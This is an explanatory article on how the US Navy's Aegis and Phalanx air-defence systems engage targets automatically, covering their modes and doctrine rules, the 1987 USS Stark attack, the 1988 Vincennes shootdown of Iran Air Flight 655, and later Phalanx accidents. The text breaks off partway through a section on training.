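# Automatic Engagement at Sea: The US Navy's Experience with Aegis and Phalanx

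## How Aegis and Phalanx came to fire automatically, and how their modes work

US Navy warships use Aegis and Phalanx to defend themselves against aircraft and missiles. Aegis links a ship's main radar, computers and long-range missiles. Phalanx is a self-contained rapid-fire gun that shoots at whatever gets past the missiles. Crews can set either system to open fire without a person approving each shot. Both have been in service since the early 1980s, and by 2018 more than eighty US warships carried Aegis. Their record includes one disaster, in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on her captain's order and killed all 290 people aboard.

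Writers on such weapons classify them by what the human does. With a human in the loop, somebody must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. Full autonomy here means that a weapon selects and engages targets with nobody approving the shots or supervising in real time. Aegis and Phalanx can both run with a human in the loop or on the loop. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst who led the drafting of US policy on autonomy in weapons, counted more than thirty nations with defensive weapons that fire under human supervision.

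### The sea-skimming missile

On 21 October 1967, two Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. NavWeaps, an online reference on naval guns, explains that navies had built their air defences to shoot down manned aircraft. The Styx was a small, fast, low-flying weapon that a minor power could buy. The US Navy had faced a similar threat in 1945, when kamikaze pilots flew their aircraft into ships off Okinawa. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces the push to automate air defence back to those raids.

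A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves. Radar waves travel almost straight while the Earth curves away beneath them, so the missile stays hidden until it is close. A standard approximation gives the distance at which a radar can first see it:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere; geometry alone would give 3.57. With the antenna at 15 metres and the missile at 5, the square roots are 3.87 and 2.24, and d is about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 84 seconds. Phalanx has a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres, according to NavWeaps, which the missile covers in about five seconds.

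The ship has the full 84 seconds only if its radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. Mounting the antenna five metres higher adds only about eight seconds, while a missile flying at twice the speed of sound leaves 37 seconds. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a U.S. Navy training course for the sailors who operate these weapons, puts the time from detecting a cruise missile to engaging it at less than a minute.

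High-flying missiles give more warning but not much more time to respond. In *Battle Group Operations* (1981), Phillips considered a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away and travelling at three times the speed of sound, which would arrive in about three minutes. In that time the defenders must establish a track, identify it, judge the threat, choose which ship will fire, pass the order, compute a trajectory, launch, guide the missile to the intercept, check the result and perhaps launch again. Phillips expected a fleet to need to run several dozen of these sequences at once. The Navy wanted a system that could fire without waiting for people mainly because of such saturation attacks, in which there are more simultaneous threats than a crew can handle one by one.

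In 1973, the Navy put a prototype Phalanx on USS King and the first development model of the Aegis radar on the test ship USS Norton Sound. Phalanx entered service in 1980 aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea. The first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, followed in 1983, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*.

### From radar track to missile

An Aegis engagement begins with the AN/SPY radar, which steers its beams electronically and can follow more than 100 objects at once. Each object it follows becomes a track, with its own number, position, course, speed and altitude. The crew watch the tracks and control the weapons from a room called the combat information center.

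A track shows where an object is and how it is moving, but the crew needs other evidence to identify it. One source is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, since its transponder may be broken or switched off.

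The central computer in Aegis, called Command and Decision, governs how the radar and weapons respond to tracks. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, it merges the data from several sensors into a single file for each track. It then applies the crew's doctrine statements. A doctrine statement is a rule, written by the crew and approved by the captain, for how Aegis should handle tracks that meet set conditions. To give an invented example, a statement could have Aegis engage any track that has no friendly identification, flies below 50 metres, moves faster than 250 metres per second and is closing on the ship.

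If the prescribed action is to engage, the Weapons Control System calculates the intercept point and when to fire, and the ship launches a missile. Many of the Navy's missiles then need a radar beam from the ship to light up the target in the last part of their flight. A Ticonderoga cruiser has four of these illuminators and an Arleigh Burke destroyer has three, according to The War Zone's 2021 interview with Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software. The number of illuminators limits how many targets the ship can light up at once, however quickly it decides to fire, although newer missiles with their own radar seekers ease this limit.

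### Four settings and the rules behind them

Aegis has four settings for its weapons. Scharre learned about them from Captain Pete Galluch, then commander of the Navy's Aegis training center at Dahlgren, Virginia. The last column gives the time to fire in the demonstration Galluch arranged for him.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What a human must do before launch | Time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
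| Manual | Displays the track and carries out orders | Direct the engagement step by step | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Decide to fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the doctrine's conditions | Nothing; a human can intervene to stop it | "A handful of heartbeats" |

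Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special moves the human onto the loop.

Each doctrine statement has its own mode setting, so a captain does not have to choose one for the whole ship. A crew can put aircraft under Auto SM and cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special. This makes it harder to say what mode a ship was in. Two ships with the same equipment may respond differently to the same track because their crews wrote different rules, and a destroyer in the Persian Gulf prepares for different missiles than one in the western Pacific.

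Work on the rules, called doctrine statements, starts months before a deployment. A doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission, the region and the intelligence, and recommends statements to the captain. The crew sort the approved statements into two kinds of package. Non-saturation doctrine is for when people have time to look at each threat. Saturation doctrine is for an attack that would overwhelm them, and Galluch told Scharre that he would group it so that one button activates everything. His crews test beforehand how the statements overlap, and activating them then takes seconds.

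Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, and the captain can delegate that authority only in writing, to the tactical action officer, who directs the combat information center during a watch. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage. He said he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no doctrine active, because a crew can fire manually fast enough against one or two threats. He worried about cruise missiles coming in from several directions while a watch team of ten or twelve people was directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter.

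The Fire Inhibit Switch, a piece of hardware separate from all of this software, can prevent a launch. Inserting its key turns on a red light. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the missiles live. While the light is red or the key is out, no current can reach the missiles, whatever command the computer sends. The crew can therefore test their doctrine safely when they arrive in a new region. They keep the switch at red, activate the doctrine and watch whether any local traffic would have triggered it.

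This test is sensible, but it covers only the traffic that passes while the crew are watching. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which worked with the Navy on Aegis, raised a related problem in the paper *Next Generation Combat Systems* (Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues, 2005). They listed "what will our automation do without our intervention" among the things that people already find hard to understand about complex combat systems, and they expected more automation to make it harder. A crew may know every statement they wrote and still misjudge how the statements will combine in a situation they did not foresee.

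### Galluch's demonstration

Scharre watched sailors demonstrate the settings in the Dahlgren simulator. Galluch played the captain, and qualified sailors sat at the consoles they would use on a ship. In manual, the sailors put a simulated track on the screen, built a firing solution and reported each step aloud. The tactical action officer turned the key to green, Galluch gave the order, and a sailor pressed the button. The officer then turned the key back to red. They repeated the shot in Semi-Auto and in Auto SM.

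In the Auto-Special run, the key was at red when the track appeared, and nothing could fire until the officer turned it. The missiles launched within seconds of his doing so, and he immediately turned the key back. Scharre had expected to see people sit back and let the machine work. In a last run, Galluch let Command and Decision fire and then ordered the crew to abort. They pushed a button, and the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight a few seconds later.

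The sea-skimming missile takes 84 seconds to reach the ship. A crew that needs a full minute to fire manually launches when the missile is about 7 kilometres away. With Semi-Auto's 30 seconds, it launches when the missile is still 16 kilometres away, which leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. Against a single missile, Semi-Auto therefore recovers much of the time lost in manual firing, and a human still decides whether to fire. Auto-Special matters most when several missiles arrive together and each needs its own half minute of attention.

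It was a simulation, though, with one track at a time and a commander who told his sailors what to shoot, so it hardly tested how crews identify tracks. The key also complicates the idea of a human on the loop. As long as an officer holds it at red and turns it for each target, a person is approving each shot, regardless of the doctrine. If the key stays at green, as it presumably would in a saturation attack, the crew can only cancel the engagement or abort a missile already in the air.

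Scharre took the officer's hand on the key as a sign that the crew did not trust the automation, and he approved. Calabrese told The War Zone that, in theory, Aegis could have run fully autonomously "from day one", and that how much of that ability crews use depends on how far they trust it. He argued that engagements now move so fast that operators have no time to be in the loop. They can instead command by negation, letting the system proceed unless they object. Although Calabrese's company sells the automation and Galluch had to answer for what it fired at, both men agree that Aegis can engage automatically and that the captain chooses when to let it.

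### Phalanx: a gun with its own radar

Phalanx puts two radars, a computer, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun and its ammunition into a single mounting. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, describes weapons of this class as built to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. The Navy designed Phalanx to work alone, although on larger ships it can also take data from Aegis. In automatic mode it goes through a fixed cycle. The distances below come from NavWeaps, and the times are for a missile travelling at 300 metres per second.

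1. **Search.** The rotating search radar picks up an object about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away, a little over a minute before impact.
2. **Threat evaluation.** The computer starts a track and compares it with its threat criteria. It can rank up to six threats at a time.
3. **Lock.** At about 5 nautical miles, with 31 seconds left, the tracking radar locks on.
4. **Fire.** At about 2 nautical miles, with 12 seconds left, the gun opens fire at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on the version.
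5. **Correction.** The tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the missile. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it.
6. **Kill assessment.** The gun stops when the target vanishes from the radar, or when it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. It then turns to the next threat.

The gun starts shooting well beyond its effective range because of the correction step, which engineers call closed-loop spotting. Its rounds leave the barrel at 1,113 metres per second and need at least 1.3 seconds to travel 1,490 metres, by which time the gun has fired 65 more. The computer is therefore adjusting a stream of bullets, which no human gunner could do by eye, and it needs some seconds of shooting before the adjustment improves the aim.

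Phalanx's threat evaluation is much simpler. According to NavWeaps, the computer checks whether a track is getting closer to the ship, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. The operator can adjust the speed limits by hand. Phalanx does not read IFF replies, so a friendly aircraft cannot identify itself to the gun. The computer also has no information about who owns the object, whether anyone is aboard or why it is heading for the ship. It therefore treats a friendly jet approaching at a speed within the limits as a target, and the crew is responsible for keeping such aircraft away from the gun or preventing it from firing at them.

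They do that mainly through the choice of mode. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another Navy training text, describes an automatic and a manual mode for antiair warfare (AAW). In AAW Auto, the gun runs through the whole cycle by itself. In manual, the computer still searches, tracks and evaluates, then displays "recommend fire", and an operator at a panel in the combat information center or near the gun fires it. The same three tests still determine whether the track is treated as a threat. The hold fire control stops the gun from shooting. In standby, the gun does not engage at all, and it was in standby aboard the frigate USS Stark when Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

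On these figures, someone who wants to stop an automatic engagement has 19 seconds between lock and the first round, and 31 between lock and impact. That is enough time for a sailor who already suspects a mistake, but one who first has to work out what the gun is tracking will probably be late. Phalanx also relies less on its crew's judgement than Aegis does. Apart from the adjustable limits, it applies rules that its designers wrote years earlier for any ship anywhere, while Aegis applies rules that its own crew wrote for a particular voyage.

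### Singer's list of Aegis modes

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite a different list of Aegis modes, from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009). The same four appear in his article for Brookings, another Washington think tank. In Brookings' *In the Loop* they are:

- Semi-Automatic: humans work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot.
- Automatic Special: humans set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out.
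- Automatic: data goes to the human operators, but the system works without them.
- Casualty: the system does whatever it calculates is best to keep the ship from being hit.

The two lists have little in common beyond some names. Singer's has no manual setting, and Scharre's has no Casualty setting. They also rank the automatic settings in opposite order. Singer describes plain Automatic as needing people less than Automatic Special does, whereas Scharre says Auto SM still needs a human action and Auto-Special does not. Their descriptions of the "special" mode are more alike than this suggests, because a doctrine statement is a way of setting priorities in advance.

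Technical documents mostly support Scharre's account. When Ticonderoga was still under construction, Phillips and Prettyman, in *Battle Group Antiair Warfare Coordination* (1981), wrote of "automated, semi-automated, and manual control mechanisms" for her class. They were discussing how a commander directs a whole group of ships, so the passage is only indirect evidence about one ship's missiles, but it shows that manual control was part of the plan. *Fire Control Systems*, a chapter of a Navy manual for gunner's mates, explains that operators manage the radar, Command and Decision and the weapons programs through doctrine statements, which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. It does not list four modes. This matches Scharre's account and predates his book by about two decades, judging by the manual's statement that the equipment will serve "well into the next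 century". Schmid and colleagues also referred to the "automated doctrine" of Aegis in 2005.

Casualty is the most doubtful item on Singer's list. In the Navy the word commonly means broken or damaged equipment. FAS's *Gunnery Officer*, a course text for officers on Aegis destroyers, uses "casualty configurations" for ways to control the gun from another console when the normal arrangement is unavailable. The Navy's occupational standard for Aegis fire controlmen (MyNavyHR, 2025) lists "electronic casualty control" with testing and repair tasks. Singer may have misread a fallback for damaged equipment as a mode in which the machine takes control as a last resort. This is a guess, and an early version of Aegis may have had a setting by that name.

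Scharre's list is better supported than Singer's. It is solid for the mid-2010s because it comes from the officer in charge of Aegis training and from a demonstration of each setting. For the 1990s and 2000s, the manuals and engineering papers confirm the system of doctrine statements but not the names of the settings. For the 1980s, Phillips and Prettyman support only the broad division into manual, semi-automated and automated control. Calabrese's remark about full autonomy partly supports Singer's account, since it confirms that the system could work without its operators. But Singer's Casualty mode suggests that the system defends the ship by doing whatever it calculates is best. In Scharre's account, Aegis has no such setting, and even in Auto-Special it fires only at tracks that fit a rule the captain approved and activated.

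## 1987 and 1988: USS Stark, USS Vincennes and the investigation

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and Stark never fired a shot. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the attack was apparently a mistake. Less than fourteen months later, the cruiser USS Vincennes, in the same gulf, shot down an airliner that her crew mistook for an attacker.

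### USS Stark

The U.S. Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the Stark's Phalanx stayed in standby throughout the attack (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted record). The technician who operated it had left the combat information center about twenty minutes earlier to go to the toilet. The gun had been intermittently failing one of its self-tests because of a badly connected wire. The crew had last fired it for calibration or training on 22 March, so a calibration was overdue. They wrongly believed that they could fire it for calibration only in an approved gunnery area.

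The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave reporters a different account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Sharp found that nobody had even switched it to manual. Brindel's worry was still reasonable, because Phalanx cannot read IFF replies and Iraqi aircraft flew past American ships every day.

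Automatic mode alone might not have saved Stark. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a 1988 analysis of the inquiry, argued that the Phalanx gun could have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside to the attacker. Stark held its course, and the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's blind zone.

The crew also had time to act without any automation. They tracked the Mirage for eleven minutes. At 21:03 local time, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship. The officer noticed the turn at about 21:07, as the pilot was launching his first missile. That missile hit at 21:09, and the second hit within half a minute.

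After the attack, commanders revised the rules of engagement, which govern when a captain may use force. The revision mainly changed their emphasis. Stark's orders had already stated that the Navy did "not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and Sharp thought them sufficient for her defence. The revised rules made clear that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had "an unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. In September 1987 the United States also warned countries whose aircraft used the Gulf that any aircraft ignoring a request to identify itself might be at risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy had reprimanded Brindel and his tactical action officer and that both would leave the service.

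### Seven minutes, 0647Z to 0654Z

The fullest account of the Vincennes shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's magnetic tapes, which recorded the radar data second by second and most operators' button presses. The team could not recover what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles. Fogarty gives times in Greenwich Mean Time, marked Z, so 0647Z was 10:17 a.m. in Iran.

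By then Vincennes had been in a gun battle for four minutes. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter, and the ship and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were shelling them. Captain Will Rogers was watching the boats on his display. He had put an experienced officer beside him to track aircraft and advise him, which left the ship's regular air warfare coordinator, who was less experienced, working mainly as a console operator.

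At 0647Z, the Aegis radar picked up an aircraft at 900 feet over the runway at Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield 47 nautical miles away. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 leaving for Dubai 27 minutes late. The airliner's transponder replied in Mode III with the code 6760 throughout the flight. An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy", following a standing instruction for all tracks that originated in Iran.

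At 0648Z, the aircraft was at 2,500 feet and climbing. The identification supervisor looked through the airline schedule at about this time. At 0649Z, with the aircraft 40 miles away, Vincennes sent the first warning, on a military distress frequency.

At 0650Z, the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported a possible F-14. Another sailor put the F-14 label on the large display. In the same minute, a shell jammed in the ship's forward gun. Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from desks in the combat information center.

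At 0651Z, Rogers's air adviser told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was 28 miles away and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless it turned. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. An officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

At 0652Z, the aircraft was 20 miles from Vincennes. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions of the kind a fighter might give off. During the next minute the aircraft climbed through 11,000 feet. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported on it at every break in the talk on the internal circuit, and soon he was saying that it was descending. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, sent the last warning on the civil distress frequency.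 At 0654Z the aircraft was 12 miles from Vincennes, at 12,370 feet and still climbing.

### The firing sequence

Well before he decided to fire, Rogers had ordered operators to illuminate the aircraft with a fire control radar at 20 miles, which the rules of engagement listed as a form of warning. The missile system supervisor pressed "request radiation assign", but the computer rejected the request because the air warfare coordinator had not authorised it. The entries in Fogarty's timeline add up to 23 such rejections.

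The coordinator, meanwhile, was pressing buttons in the wrong order. He pressed "assign", then "engage", and the console responded with the message "select weapon". He pressed "assign" again, then "engage" three more times, and still had not selected a weapon. On the recording of a radio warning that Vincennes was sending at that moment, a voice in the background calls out "Standard missile, hit Standard missile". The rest took 38 seconds:

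- **06:54:05.** Rogers turns the firing key.
- **06:54:08.** The coordinator presses "Standard missile", and the console accepts the order.
- **Next few seconds.** The supervisor's radar request goes through. He asks the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and the coordinator does.
- **06:54:19.** The supervisor presses "firing authorize".
- **06:54:22.** The first missile leaves the launcher, followed a second later by another.
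- **06:54:43.** The first missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet, 8 nautical miles from the ship. All 290 people aboard die.

People therefore took every step that led to the launch, and Aegis delayed the launch until they had taken those steps in the right order. The radar warning that Rogers had ordered at 20 miles apparently did not begin until after he turned the key. The pilots would not have noticed it anyway, because airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such a radar.

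Phalanx played no part. One of the ship's two mounts was out of order, and the other was in AAW Auto but with hold fire on. The airliner never came within Phalanx's range.

The public record does not establish which automatic rules were active in Aegis. Censors blacked out the first item in Fogarty's section on doctrine statements. One legible statement labelled unknown tracks as assumed enemies if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, about three times the airliner's speed or more. Others alerted the operators, including one for inbound aircraft 15 to 30 miles away. Fogarty wrote that no track set off an alert during the engagement, which is hard to reconcile with the airliner having flown straight through that range. The redaction leaves some doubt about how the crew had configured the ship, but much less about the launch, because the recorded button presses account for it without any automatic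 rule.

### How the crew came to see a diving F-14

The stray Mode II reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The identification supervisor used a separate IFF panel that accepted replies only from a chosen distance, called the range gate. He had set the gate on Bandar Abbas when he selected the airliner's track, and he left that track selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed on Bandar Abbas. The weather that morning was bending radio signals along the surface and carrying them unusually far. A military aircraft parked at the airfield could therefore have answered the query, and its reply would have appeared on the panel as if it came from the airliner.

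Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had replied, but the tapes support his explanation. Command and Decision, which matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, recorded only Mode III code 6760 for Flight 655. Airbus had also never delivered an airliner that could send a Mode II reply.

Fogarty found no Iranian F-14 that took off beside the airliner, though some later accounts describe one. The report of an F-14 was believable because at least one was based at Bandar Abbas and F-14s had flown patrols from there on each of the previous eight days. The next aircraft to leave was a C-130 military transport, about seven minutes after the airliner and almost as the missiles were launching. Its transponder was using Mode I code 11, which Fogarty thought an operator might have confused with Mode II code 1100. The C-130 took off too late to explain the report at 0650Z, though it may have affected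 what people remembered. An American F-14 did take off at 0647Z, but from the carrier USS Forrestal outside the Gulf.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Several operators remembered figures that differed from the tapes, as in these cases:

| Distance from Vincennes | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude an operator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
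| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The operators remembered the aircraft as higher than it was early on and lower than it was later, so they remembered a climbing aircraft as diving. A simple explanation for one figure, an air controller's memory of 7,800 feet at six miles, is that the wreck fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

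That cannot account for the reports before the launch. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, his mind rejected information that did not fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused the two numbers on his screen, or read out only the falling distance, which listeners took for altitude. These explanations are plausible but unproven. Three other people supported the petty officer's account, but they were listening to the same circuits, and Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had all reached it independently.

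The track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. Sides had also detected it and numbered it 4131 on the ships' shared data link. Aegis matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. At 0651Z the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 0652Z.

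Anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 would then have read another aircraft's data. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and two of the crew later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which was doing about 380. The other aircraft was above 11,000 feet, however, so a single reading of its altitude would not have given 7,800. Fogarty ruled out a fault in the link because no two aircraft had the number 4131 at once, but that does not rule out a person using the old number.

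The design of the displays made all these mistakes harder to catch. Rogers and his advisers sat before four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show live altitude. They had to check altitude on a small read-out on their own consoles and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers did not usually use his read-out because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it.

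### Fogarty's findings and the two endorsements

Fogarty concluded that the recorded data were correct and that Aegis "functioned as designed". He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used those data as his only source of tactical information. Advocates and critics of automation have argued about that statement ever since. It is cautious, since the data would have shown Rogers a steady climb and a Mode III code, but not that the aircraft was an airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

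Fogarty nevertheless found that Rogers had acted prudently on his crew's information in the three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat. He found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and held that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle. His superiors approved most of these findings but disagreed about how much the false reports of descent had mattered.

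General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last of these reports to the captain "may have been pivotal". He blamed Rogers's air adviser for passing it on as fact when a glance at his read-out would have shown the altitude increasing. Crowe called the error the most puzzling of all but thought it unlikely to have determined the decision to fire. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that Rogers first heard it was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before he made the decision. Crowe did not think the F-14 label was decisive either, because without it the track would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

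The timeline partly supports both Crowe and Crist. Vincennes announced at 0651Z that she meant to fire, before the reports of a dive began, which favours Crowe. But Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing, and the reports of a dive came between then and his decision, which favours Crist. Rogers was also under pressure because the aircraft was getting closer and his missiles became less effective inside ten miles. Fogarty's view of the evidence leans towards Crist's, because he called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

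Under the standing instruction behind the label, every aircraft from Iran began as an assumed enemy, so the crew needed evidence to clear it and had only minutes to find any. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." Crist said he would correct the instruction. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a range gate that would follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

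Crist had also issued an administrative censure to one officer. On Crowe's advice, the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw it. The Secretary's memorandum is printed with the version of the report that the U.S. Department of Defense released in 1988, which has the officer's name blacked out. The Navy punished nobody for the shootdown of Flight 655, although it had ended the careers of two officers for failing to defend Stark.

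### Challenges to the official account

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, held its own inquiry in 1988 and concentrated on the warnings. Vincennes had sent most of them on a military frequency that airliners cannot receive. ICAO doubted that the pilots would have recognised the first calls on the civil distress frequency as meant for them. Fogarty's transcripts support that doubt, because Vincennes addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed, and only the final call, from Sides, included a transponder code.

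Crowe blamed the pilots for not monitoring the distress frequency, but Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen to it. He also agreed that the Navy's warnings were ambiguous. American ships in the Gulf had only one radio that could reach civil aircraft, and retuning it to an air traffic control frequency could take an hour. The Navy responded by rewording the warning, and Crist considered the new version adequate.

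Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, attacked the Navy's account in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989. He wrote that Vincennes had behaved aggressively for weeks before the shootdown and that he was astonished to hear it intended to fire. Fogarty had already recorded that two of Carlson's sailors thought the track was an ordinary airline flight. They said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember it. Carlson had judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

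His judgement shows that another crew could read the same track correctly. But his position was easier, because Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was due to pass Sides at a distance, while it was flying almost straight at Vincennes. Fogarty credited Rogers with holding his fire until the aircraft was well inside 15 miles, which counts against the charge of aggression.

In July 1992, *Newsweek* published "Sea of Lies", in which John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Navy of a cover-up. They reported that Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters when she fired and that Rogers had sought a fight with the gunboats. Crowe, by then retired, denied any cover-up before the House Armed Services Committee that month.

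*Newsweek* was right about the ship's position. The fuller release of Fogarty's report includes a finding, left out of his executive summary, that Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the gun battle. The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers there if they still posed an imminent threat, so the Navy's defence depends on what the boats were doing. At 0639Z the task force commander asked Vincennes to verify that the boats were not leaving, and the ship replied that they were closing. Montgomery's captain also reported that two of them appeared to approach. If the boats were withdrawing, Rogers did not need to be fighting under the airliner's route, however reasonable his decision to fire looked once the aircraft was ten miles away.

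## 1989 to 2026: accidents, changes in practice and combat

In the eight years after the loss of Flight 655, Phalanx guns hit friendly ships or aircraft three times. In two of those accidents the gun apparently selected the target automatically, and in the third an officer gave the order to fire.

### Three Phalanx accidents

In October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the US East Coast. By the usual account, the gun hit the drone and then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer.

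This accident is the least well documented of the three, but the account is consistent with how the gun assesses kills. The gun might still classify a drone that falls in one large piece as a threat. If so, the gun worked as designed, and the human error was holding the exercise with another ship in the line of fire.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. In the Pentagon's account, Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in an automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, which was two or three miles away, but nobody was killed. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile that threatened the group. National Security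 Journal also mentions Phalanx locking onto chaff from friendly ships.

Sceptics point out that Phalanx is supposed to ignore anything below a minimum speed, and chaff drifts with the wind. They suspect that a sailor on Jarrett fired the gun by mistake, though they have no direct evidence. Their objection is reasonable, so it is probable but not certain that Jarrett's gun engaged the wrong target automatically.

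Stray Phalanx rounds are dangerous well beyond the distance at which the gun can reliably hit a missile. NavWeaps gives their maximum range as 5,500 metres, more than three times the gun's effective range, so Missouri was within reach. The naval gun fires solid tungsten rounds that do not self-destruct, so a ship's crew has to keep the line of fire clear. When the US Army adapted Phalanx to shoot down mortar rounds over its bases, it used ammunition that self-destructs in flight to reduce the danger to people below.

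The third accident happened on 4 June 1996, when a US Navy A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri during a joint exercise. The target was a banner of radar-reflecting material that should have been easy to lock onto, but the gun's radar locked onto the aircraft instead. According to a US Pacific Fleet spokesman cited in The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the weather was clear and the gun was firing at 3,000 rounds a minute. At 50 rounds a second, even a prompt order to stop would have come too late. The aircraft's engines caught fire and its hydraulics failed, but both crewmen ejected and survived.

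According to National Security Journal, a review board found that Yuugiri's Phalanx was in manual control and that the gunnery officer ordered it to fire before the A-6 was out of the engagement area. The radar had selected the wrong object. Manual control did not protect the aircraft because the officer, who could have waited, gave the order without checking what the gun was aimed at.

### Training and displays after Vincennes

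The Navy's main research response to the shootdown of Flight 655 was a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which the Office of Naval Research began in about 1990. Its psychologists studied how officers identify aircraft when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. They found that experienced officers usually match what they see to a familiar pattern and act on it, and seldom list and compare their options. This works well unless the pattern is wrong. The petty officer on Vincennes who kept reporting a descending F-14 had probably matched what he saw to the wrong pattern.

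One group of researchers trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it, to speak up about errors and to review their own performance after each exercise. In simulators, these teams did better than teams without the training.

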